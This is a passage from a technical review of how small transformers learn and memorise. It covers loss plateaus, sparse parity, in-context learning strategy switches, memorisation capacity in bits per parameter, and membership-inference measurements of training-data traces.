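He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of narrow heads, only a few of which are active at a time. About 25% of these narrow heads did work that had been spread over several of the original heads. One narrow head, which predicted "you" when an earlier passage suggested it, came almost equally from two original heads in the same layer. Both were already known to repeat earlier patterns, so they could simply be duplicating each other in this case.

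Anthropic's researchers were later more cautious about what such results show. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. They also doubted whether the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, captured something that real heads do.

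They also distinguished superposition from a single head doing several jobs. In the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, one head linked the two parts of a year such as 1776, linked the parts of long words, and helped track the width of lines. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write the results of unrelated jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart without help from other heads. A single neuron has only one output direction, so later layers can tell its jobs apart only by using other neurons as well.

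Jermyn and colleagues thought the largest remaining problem was to explain why heads attend where they do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. But Luger and colleagues note that they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which hides competition between several earlier tokens. So they don't know how often real heads follow a priority rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", as the cancelling head does.

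## What do loss curves on fresh data show, and what do they hide?

On fresh data, the running training loss follows the population loss, so a lasting drop means the network has become better at predicting new examples. Usually it has learned some new structure, although cutting the learning rate can also lower the loss by reducing noise in the weights. On a plateau, no new structure is lowering the loss, but the weights may still be changing. Two networks with the same loss can also work in different ways.

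### Plateaus that match simpler predictors

In a toy task, an experimenter can calculate the loss of an incomplete solution and check whether the loss curve flattens at that value. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) did this in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* for n-gram rules, which set the probabilities of the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen rule, so the model can't store the rule in its weights and has to work it out from earlier tokens.

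It can do this by counting. Suppose the sequence so far is

```
2  0  3  1  0  1  2  0  3  1  0  4  2  0
```

| Predictor | Tokens it counts | Probability that 3 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | All tokens so far | 2/14 |
| Bigram | Tokens that followed an earlier 0 | 2/4 |
| Trigram | Tokens that followed an earlier 2 0 | 2/2 |

Varre and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer, with two heads in the first layer, on 32-token sequences generated by trigram rules over a vocabulary of five tokens. Training ran for 16,384 steps of 128 sequences each. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted like the bigram counter. Then one head shifted its attention to the token before that, and the model predicted like the trigram counter. In another run, with rules that depended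 on three earlier tokens, the plateaus in the test loss lined up with the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram counters.

The model pauses at these points because the gradient almost vanishes there. With $p$ for the true probabilities and $q_\theta$ for the model's, the gradient of the population loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_c \big(q_\theta(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ln q_\theta(c \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right]$$

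If sequences are grouped by rule and current token, a perfect bigram predictor makes the same predictions throughout each group. These predictions are wrong for most individual sequences, because they ignore the token before the current one, but right on average over the group. If a small change in the weights also affects the predictions equally throughout the group, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero.

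Varre and colleagues proved that this happens for every such counter in their simplified transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. In a real run the gradient is small instead of zero, and they suggest that noise or the curvature of the loss eventually lets the model leave the plateau. In their measurements, the gradient stayed small on the plateaus and spiked during the jumps, which fits this account. The theory doesn't predict how long a plateau will last.

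The number of plateaus depends on the model as well as the data. With MLP layers added, a single head learned to attend to both relevant tokens at once, and the loss curve had only one intermediate plateau, at the unigram loss.

### Heads that learn one after another

Stages also appear when the rule is the same in every sequence and a single layer is enough. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used a vocabulary of 50 tokens in which each token depends on the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four. The logits of the true distribution are

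$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \left(\frac14 \sum_{i \in I(k)} x_{t-i}\right)$$

where $x_{t-i}$ is a vector that marks the token $i$ steps back, $I(k)$ is the set of distances in group $k$, and $A_k$ is a fixed random matrix. The matrices have scales of 28.9, 17 and 10, so the four nearest tokens matter most.

At step 60, all three heads of a one-layer transformer were attending mainly to the nearest group, although the model could have given each group its own head from the start. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The model's predictions went through the same stages. They first came close to those of a separately trained model that could see only the last 4 tokens, then to those of an 8-token model, and finally to those of a 12-token model.

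These runs used 9,000 stored sequences, and each appeared more than 600 times. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on a simpler model with a new batch at every step and found the same stages, so the stages don't depend on overfitting.

When all three groups were equally important in further runs of the simpler model, it learned in only two stages, first one group and then the other two together. When all the heads started with identical weights, they received identical gradients and could never become different, so the model learned only the nearest group. Its loss stayed above the floor, and more training would not have helped, even though the same architecture could solve the whole task.

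### Progress during a flat loss

That model was stuck, but a flat loss can also come just before a sudden success. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this with sparse parity in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a list of $n$ random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the target is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to discover which bits matter, and with $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible choices. Finding two of the three bits doesn't help predict the target, because the third is as likely to reverse the sign of their product as to leave it unchanged. The loss therefore stays at ln 2, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half, until the network uses all three.

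"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" reports training many kinds of network on fresh batches to compute the parity of a few unknown bits in a random input. Nearly all the loss curves had a long flat stretch followed by a rapid drop. The networks were probably not finding the right bits by random search, because some runs would then have succeeded early, and none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended much more on the initial weights than on the random examples drawn afterwards.

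The gradient can contain a faint signal from the first step. Suppose there are 11 bits, two of which matter, and a single unit that adds up all the bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards the unit for agreeing with the target, the average gradient has a size of 0.123 for the weights of the two relevant bits and 0.014 for the other nine. In a batch of 256 examples, noise adds a scatter of about 0.044 to each weight's gradient. The signal from one batch is therefore weak, but it adds up over many steps. It gets weaker as $n$ and $k$ grow, so larger problems are slower to learn.

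Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network whose weights they could track exactly. The network splits the bits into $k$ groups, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. All weights start at 1. Training on the population gradient changes only the weights of the relevant bits. For $k = 3$, these weights obey $dw/dt = w^2$, so $w = 1/(1-t)$. With 100 bits in each group, the error rate is as follows.

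| Time | Weight of each relevant bit | Weight of every other bit | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0% |

After four fifths of the time, the relevant weights have grown fivefold, but the network's error is still 47%. The researchers proved that for $k \geq 3$, the share of the time spent at an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger. For ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually during the plateau and looked different when they trained the network on noise.

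Something similar happens in small transformers. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head model on sequences of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The model had to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. They drew 256 new sequences at every step, and plotted only the training curves because the test curves were nearly identical. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the right positions was already rising. The model had also learned to copy the first number by then, which hardly affected the loss because that number is only one of the 32 predictions in each sequence.

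Researchers tested whether attention was slowing the model's learning by changing it directly. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new model the trained model's embeddings and attention weights and trained only the rest, there was no significant plateau. Giving it the trained MLP weights instead made little difference. These interventions are better evidence than a measure that rises before the loss falls, since such a measure might be unrelated to the fall.

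### Sudden jumps in a smooth average

A smooth curve can also hide sudden learning. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) mixes many parity tasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each task stays flat and then drops, but the drops come at different times, so the mean loss falls smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies the same mixture of tasks with a simpler model.

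Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the size of this effect by training a small network on 64 parity tasks with two relevant bits each, with each task's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. The most common task supplies 21% of the examples and the rarest 0.33%. Guessing gives a loss of one bit per example, so learning the most common task lowers the average loss by 0.21 bits, but learning the rarest lowers it by only 0.0033 bits. With their batch size of 512, if a tenth of the examples still come from unlearned tasks, the loss varies by about 0.013 bits from batch to batch, which is enough to hide the rarest task's drop in the running training loss.

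The network learned all 64 tasks by step 13,700. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task. The network generally learned more common tasks first, but not in strict order of frequency.

The same applies to skip-trigrams. Each of the five rules in the earlier generator lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, so separate steps might be visible. If 500 rules split the same total reduction equally, each would lower the loss by 0.0005 nats, and the curve would look smooth even if the model learned each rule in an instant.

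Plotting each task's loss separately helps, but learning one task can still involve several stages. In another experiment on fresh batches, Minniti and colleagues used targets that are 0 when two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. One hidden bit was specific to the task, and the other was a parity that eight tasks shared. Without either hidden bit, a predictor's loss is at least 0.81 bits. Given one of them, the target is certain half of the time and equally likely to be 0 or 1 otherwise, so the loss is at least 0.5 bits. For one task, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits early on, stayed there for roughly 10,000 steps and then dropped to near zero. The plateau matches the minimum loss given one hidden bit, but this doesn't prove that the network computes the two bits separately, since any method that removes the same amount of uncertainty would give the same plateau. The evidence for n-gram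 counters is stronger because researchers also examined the attention heads.

### A change of strategy

A network can change its method even after it has learned one that works. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* describes such a change in the small two-layer attention-only transformer mentioned earlier. Each training sequence contains two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image, the query, which the model has to label. One of the first two characters always belongs to the same class as the query, and each class keeps the same label throughout training.

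The model can find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It can also memorize which label belongs to the query's class. Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence, so a low loss on these sequences, or on test sequences of the same kind, can't show which method the model uses.

To separate in-context learning from memory, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. In-context learning then produces the swapped label, and memory produces the original one. Early in training, the model mostly gave the swapped label. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model shifted toward the original label, and eventually gave it almost every time.

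The model's final method, though, is a hybrid that uses remembered associations to choose among the labels in the sequence, instead of relying on memory alone. When the right label was missing from the sequence, the model did barely better than chance. It ranked the right label above the other label 98.7% of the time when the right label was present but attached to a character of the wrong class. The method's rules are skip-trigrams of the form [label]…[query] → [label], which the model spreads over the heads of the second layer.

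The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put its final weights into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before, except those from the very start of training. The main change was in the first layer. Its heads had attended to the previous token, which attached each character to the label after it and let the second layer look for the label with a matching character. Later these heads attended to their own token, and the second layer matched the query with the label itself.

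A one-layer model can also learn this hybrid method, but the two-layer model relied on its first layer. Removing the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its effect on the values reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Chance accuracy is 50%.

The two methods compete for the first layer but share the second, which helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. A new model trained on sequences that only in-context learning could solve plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer and output weights of a model that had already converged on the hybrid method.

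### Similar losses, different behaviour

Two models that differ from the start can also have similar losses. One experimenter trained two small attention-only transformers on the 24-letter sequences described earlier, in which a random block of six letters appears four times. One model had two layers, and the other had a single layer with "smeared keys", which blend each token's key with the previous token's. This lets a single layer attend to the letter that followed an earlier copy of the current letter, which normally takes two layers.

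After 10,000 training steps, each on 256 random sequences, the one-layer model had a test loss of 1.24 nats and the two-layer model had a test loss of 1.40. The lowest possible loss is about 0.71 nats because 5 of the 23 predictions are for random letters, so neither model had learned the task completely.

The weights showed that both models had learned to avoid giving the same letter twice in a row. This is usually right, because a random letter matches the one before it only one time in 26. On sequences built from doubled letters, such as AABBCC, both models' losses rose to 2.31 nats. The training distribution includes these sequences, but only one block in 17,576 has this form, so the extra loss adds less than 0.0001 nats to the average.

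The experimenter also inferred from the weights that the one-layer model mostly copied from the most recent block and, with less confidence, that the two-layer model copied from the first. In training all four blocks are identical, so copying from either one gives the same result. To tell the models apart, the experimenter began each test sequence with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and measured the loss on the last 12 letters.

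| The last 12 letters repeat | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| The second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Guessing evenly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26 nats, so the two-layer model did far worse than guessing when the second block was repeated. The small difference between the test losses did not reveal this. A zero gap between training and test loss applies only to the training distribution. The training generator never puts two different blocks in one sequence, so such sequences contribute nothing to the population loss. A model could get all of them wrong without changing its training or test loss.

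## What is memorised when the gap is zero?

A network can have the same loss on training and test data and still have memorised a great deal. The rules of the skip-trigram task are arbitrary, so a model can't infer from 0 and 4 that a 9 should follow. If it predicts the 9, it must have stored that rule in its weights. The earlier generator has five rules, each with one of 12 possible outputs, so specifying the outputs takes 5 × log₂ 12, or about 17.9 bits. Storing these rules improves the model's predictions on every sequence the generator can produce, so training and test loss fall together.

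### Rules and examples

Storing arbitrary associations that belong to the distribution itself is rule memorisation. Example memorisation means fitting particular training examples better than unseen ones from the same distribution. Leaving an example out of training can tell the two apart. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the memorisation of an example $z$ as the change in the model's expected loss on $z$ when $z$ is in the training set. Written so that more memorisation gives a higher score, this is

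$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; z) \mid z \text{ left out}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; z) \mid z \text{ included}]$$

The lookup table from the first section scores 2.475 nats on every stored example, because it can only guess once that example is removed. A model that has learned the skip-trigrams scores practically zero, because each rule applies about 560,000 times in a run of 2.56 million sequences and removing one sequence makes no difference. To show that the model relies on memory for [0]…[4] → [9], the experimenter would have to remove every sequence in which that rule applies. The model would then have no way to work out the 9.

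Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *How much do language models memorize?*, calling information about a particular dataset "unintended memorization" and information about the process that generated the data "generalization". A skip-trigram table counts as generalisation under this definition. That is reasonable, but it's easy to misread as meaning that the model inferred the rules from something more general. It didn't, and learning five of the rules wouldn't help it predict a sixth.

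### Fresh sequences from a fixed set of tasks

The distinction is harder to draw when every sequence is new but comes from one of a limited number of hidden tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with Markov chains, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Before training, they drew $K$ tables of transition probabilities at random, each defining a chain with ten states. They kept the tables fixed and trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences of up to 256 states from these chains.

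The model can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also work out which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use a table stored in its weights. This gives good predictions earlier in the sequence but works only for those chains. When a state appears for the first time, a model that counts has no earlier examples of what follows it, so its average loss can be no lower than ln 10, or 2.303 nats. A model that has identified the chain has an average loss of about 1.93 nats, the average entropy of a row if all possible rows are equally likely.

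With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer learned to recognise them and never learned to count transitions. With more, it learned to count first. If it trained for long enough, it then switched to stored tables and lost its ability to predict new chains. The switch took longer as the number of chains grew, and by extrapolation it would never happen above roughly 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the model had memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

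A test set of new sequences from the same $K$ chains can't reveal the switch, because stored tables work equally well on it. Gibson and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on sequences from new chains. The training loss also reveals the switch, but only because they could calculate the lowest loss that counting can achieve. A model with a lower loss must be using stored information about the chains.

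They also found that the model uses the stored information when it predicts. When it relies on memory, its second attention layer averages information about neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector that identifies the chain. When they took this vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain, the model predicted with the first chain's table.

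Whether this is rule or example memorisation depends on the distribution being considered. If it contains only these $K$ chains, their tables are rules. If the chains are a sample from a larger population, the model fits the $K$ training chains but fails on others, which is ordinary overfitting with chains, rather than sequences, as the examples. Generating more sequences doesn't help because it adds no new chains.

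An earlier experiment suggests that learning speed, rather than limited memory, explains why models generalise when there are many tasks. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a one-layer transformer 100 items with labels, followed by a copy of one of the items, whose label it had to predict. The items were random vectors from a fixed set of $K$, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it. They tested copying with items the model had never trained on, and memory with familiar items that had no copy in the sequence.

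The model memorised when $K$ was well below 10,000 and copied when $K$ was well above it. Near the threshold, most runs did either one or the other, depending on the random starting values. The model's MLP had enough capacity to memorise more than 10,000 items. At one bit per label, that many items need only 10,000 bits, and the MLP had roughly 300,000 parameters or more. In separate tests, the same kind of MLP could memorise 50,000 items. The time needed to memorise grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying didn't depend on $K$. Whichever method the model learns first removes most of the loss and leaves little gradient for learning the other.

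Their theory also predicted that the threshold would grow as the number of items in the sequence raised to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Gibson and colleagues later tested the speed explanation directly in their own model. Slowing the part that learns to count doubled the lower threshold of 94 chains, and giving the model the chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the MLP that turns the chain's vector into predictions.

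### Counting the bits

Random facts make it possible to measure how much a model has stored. If each input has a label drawn at random from $V$ possibilities, a model can only beat guessing by storing labels. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapt a measure from Morris and colleagues to this case. Over $n$ facts, the total stored is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\log_2 V + \log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

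Each term is the guessing loss minus the model's loss, in bits. Suppose a model with 2,000 parameters has trained on 1,000 facts with 12 possible labels:

| Probability of the right label | Number of facts | Bits per fact | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3.57 | 2,142 |
| 1/12 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −3.06 | −306 |

The model has stored 1,836 bits, or 0.92 bits per parameter. Confident mistakes lower this total, so two models with the same accuracy can have different totals. To find the model's capacity, the experimenter trains it on larger and larger sets of facts until the total stops rising.

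The formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of memorisation. It gives about 3,570 bits for the lookup table from the first section, and all of them are example memorisation, because new sequences in that task have random targets. But if a generator fixes 1,000 random facts once and then keeps drawing from them, a model that stores the same number of bits has memorised the generator's rules, and its test loss is as low as its training loss.

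### Writing the weights by hand

These measurements show how much a network stores, but not how it stores it. In July 2026, a group of researchers challenged others to write the weights of a small network by hand, without gradient descent, so that it stores as many facts as a trained one. Each fact pairs two random input tokens with a random label, so there is no pattern to find and the network can only memorise.

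To find out which components matter, they trained many versions of a one-layer transformer and searched for the largest number of facts each could learn perfectly. Adding an MLP let the network learn 60% to 373% more facts, depending on the other components. Attention contributed little, and most versions learned more facts when they instead added the two tokens' embeddings, using a different embedding table for each position. In the two designs they scaled up, the number of facts grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

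Their own hand-written solution uses neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. Each label gets a set of neurons that must stay silent for every fact with that label, and every neuron in the set lowers the label's logit when it is active. The right label then has a logit of exactly zero, while a wrong label usually has at least one active neuron pushing it down. The four strings from the section on small transformers show why one neuron per label isn't enough. Leaving out the constant Q, the pairs AC and BD lead to T, and AD and BC lead to F. No single neuron that adds a number for each token can be silent for AC and BD and active for both of the others, for the same reason that no sum of skip-trigrams could solve that task. Two neurons per label are enough:

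| Pair | T's neurons | F's neurons | Logit of T | Logit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A D | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B C | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |

T's first neuron, for instance, adds 1 for A, −1 for B, −1 for C and 1 for D. When there are many labels, a realistic network has too few neurons to give each label its own, so the labels have to share neurons.

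If the network only has to get 90% of the facts right, the hand-written version's capacity grows almost as fast with size as a trained network's, but trained networks hold about 9.7 times as many facts. When the researchers wrote only the embeddings by hand and trained the output weights, this factor fell to about 3.5. For perfect accuracy, the fully hand-written version fell further behind as the networks grew. So gradient descent finds a much denser way of storing facts than the best one the researchers could write by hand, and it isn't yet clear what that method is.

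### How many exposures storage takes

Estimates of capacity depend on how often each fact appears in training. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Their models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

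Every run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 500 passes through a dataset of 4 million sequences and far more through a smaller one. On the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, the models had stored less by the end. The researchers expected more epochs to bring these models closer to capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, came closer to training on fresh data. They invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, and wrote a new biography each time a person appeared in training. With 50 sentence templates for each of six attributes, in any order, there are about 11 trillion possible biographies per person. The model was therefore trained on the same facts many times, but almost never on the same text. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about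 1 bit after 100. Each person's attributes contain about 48 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of roughly 4 million people.

Models without MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures, so the MLP may matter less in deeper networks than in the one-layer networks above. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. With a special token in front of the useful text, it fell only by a factor of two.

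| Estimate | What the model stores | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Hundreds or more | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in reworded biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in reworded biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for short inputs | Many epochs | 0.785 |

These figures come from different architectures and kinds of data, so exposure doesn't explain all the differences between them. Song and Ye measured the effect of repetition more directly. If a dataset fills a fraction $f$ of a model's estimated capacity, the model needs about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ epochs to get 99% of the labels right. That is about 37 epochs if the dataset fills a tenth of the capacity and 3,100 if it fills half, both far more than a single pass.

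A model trained repeatedly on one random string goes through the two kinds of memorisation in turn. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained existing language models for 100 epochs on a string of 1,024 random letters. In the first few epochs, a model with a billion parameters learned only which letters the string used, and guessed evenly among them. This would help it predict any other string from the same alphabet. After about eight epochs, it began to learn which letter came at each position, which helps only on that one string. With a larger alphabet, the models were less accurate during the guessing phase but memorised the string sooner. They forgot old strings when trained on new ones, but forgot less as they went through more strings.

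### Does one exposure leave a trace?

A gradient step lowers the loss on its own batch, so every example has some effect on the model at first. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) calls this effect instantaneous memorisation just after the update, persistent memorisation at later steps, and residual memorisation at the end of training. Each term compares the model with the same model had it not trained on that example.

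Researchers usually look for residual memorisation with a membership-inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given text was in the training data. They often evaluate these attacks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Good comparisons are hard to make because the two sets of text must come from the same distribution. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training text and articles from after 2022 as unseen text. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, could identify 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking a model from late in its first epoch and comparing text it has already trained on with later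 text from the same shuffled dataset. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the loss to tell the two sets apart gave AUCs of 0.506 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. None of the five other attacks tested on these models did significantly better than chance.

Training on a passage may still leave a trace, but some texts are much easier to predict than others, and this variation can hide a small effect. If the average loss per passage varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and training on a passage once lowers its loss by 0.02 nats, the AUC for telling trained passages from unseen ones by their loss is only about 0.511.

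A stronger attack removes most of this variation by comparing a model's loss on each text with other models' losses on the same text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models per attack, each on a random half of a collection of web text. These gave the expected loss on each text for models that had trained on it and for models that hadn't. For models with 10 million to about a billion parameters, trained for a single epoch, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Of the 1,000 texts it most confidently identified as training data for one model, 713 were in that model's training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

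So one exposure leaves a weak but detectable trace. None of those 713 texts was practical to extract. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one, the model had roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the next 50. A second exposure made the trace easier to detect. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model trained for two epochs on half as much text, which kept the total number of tokens the same.

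*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) also found a large effect of repetition. Its best attack, set to produce very few false positives, identified 10% of training sequences that occurred once and up to 60% of those with many copies. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that adding a ninth copy of a passage to eight existing ones still lowered the loss by a further 0.08 per token on average, with the reduction spread fairly evenly over the tokens.

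Later training weakens memorisation. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to identify as training data than early ones. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) inserted a special batch into training once and tracked how well the model remembered it. The model forgot much of the batch, but its memory levelled off at a baseline that was higher for larger models. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that random strings that had appeared 20 times became about 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 further steps. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than strings the model had never trained on.

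Even so, training leaves enough trace of the texts to reveal their order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the probability a model gave to each training text with the text's position in the training run. Later texts tended to have higher probabilities, an effect too small to see in individual texts but clear over many. A model trained on similar data in a different order showed almost no correlation with the first model's order, so the later texts weren't just easier to predict. The correlation usually survived further training on other data. Some of the models were trained on part of their data twice, so not every trace comes from a single exposure.

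Coarser measurements miss this effect. *Pythia* (2023) found that training order had little influence on which passages a model could reproduce word for word, and in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), a finished model predicted early and late training text about equally well on average. These results are compatible with the correlation, because a small rise in probability is rarely enough to make a model reproduce a whole passage, and differences in difficulty between texts can easily hide the rise in an average.

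Another way to measure the trace is to look for a sudden drop in the running training loss at the start of a second epoch. Any such drop should equal the average memorisation left from one exposure, although the optimiser, reshuffling and learning-rate changes can distort it. The earlier estimate of about 0.05 nats for one exposure in a small model is consistent with the weak signals above.

### Strong memorisation with a tiny average

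On fresh data, only the re-measured training loss reflects example memorisation, and it does so only as an average. If an example is left out of training, the model's loss on it is a test loss. Averaging the leave-one-out scores over a large training set therefore gives approximately the expected gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{mem}(z_i)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta) - L_S(\theta)]$$

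A few examples can have very large scores even when the average is near zero. If a model trains on a million examples and memorises 100 of them, lowering its loss on each of those by 3 nats, the gap is 0.0003 nats. The standard error with the 10,000-example test set from the section on fresh data was 0.016 nats, over 50 times the gap, so that test set is too small to detect it.

In a large language model, the average gap between re-measured training loss and test loss has to be small. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it could store 3.6 bits per parameter and used all of this capacity to memorise individual examples, it would have 0.0019 bits for each training token, so the gap could be at most about 0.0013 nats. But a hundredth of that capacity would be enough to store 100 million tokens word for word, if the model's loss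 on them would otherwise have been 2 nats per token. Memorising them would widen the average gap by about 0.00001 nats.

In practice memorisation is very uneven. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimated leave-one-out scores for news articles by training hundreds of models for several epochs each on different subsets. For 85% of the articles, the score never rose above 0.2, but a small share had much higher scores, and this tail grew longer with more training.

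The test loss does not reveal memorisation either. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a model trained repeatedly on a small text dataset that contained a random secret inserted by the researchers. The test loss reached its minimum at epoch 10, then rose as the model overfitted. Memorisation of the secret climbed rapidly and peaked at the same epoch, so stopping at the lowest test loss would have kept the model that remembered the secret best.

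## What changes when the dataset is fixed?

On a fixed dataset, the gap between training and test loss depends on the number of stored examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) varied this number while keeping the task and model the same. In their version of the skip-trigram task, each sequence contained exactly one token from 10 to 19 among tokens from 0 to 9, and a one-layer attention-only transformer had to output that token, which takes ten skip-trigrams. On fresh data, the training and test loss coincided and dropped sharply when the model learned the rules. With only 512 stored examples, the test loss fell long after the training loss. The same thing happened with two other tasks, one of which was five-digit addition.

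### Storing examples or learning features

The clearest picture of what a model does with too few examples comes from an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used inputs made of 10,000 numbers, or features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten nonzero features. They scaled every input to length 1. The network computes

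$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ consists of only two numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on $T$ stored examples and used all of them at every step, so the running and re-measured training loss are the same here.

Because $h$ has two numbers, it can be plotted as a point. When $T$ was small, the points for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. This arrangement can store examples perfectly. Two random inputs share a nonzero feature only about 1% of the time, so suppose that the stored examples have none in common. Let $h_i$ be the corner for example $x_i$, and set $W = \sum_i h_i x_i^\top$ and $b = -\beta \sum_i x_i$. When the input is example $j$, the output on the features of example $i$ is

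$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot h_j - \beta)\; x_i$$

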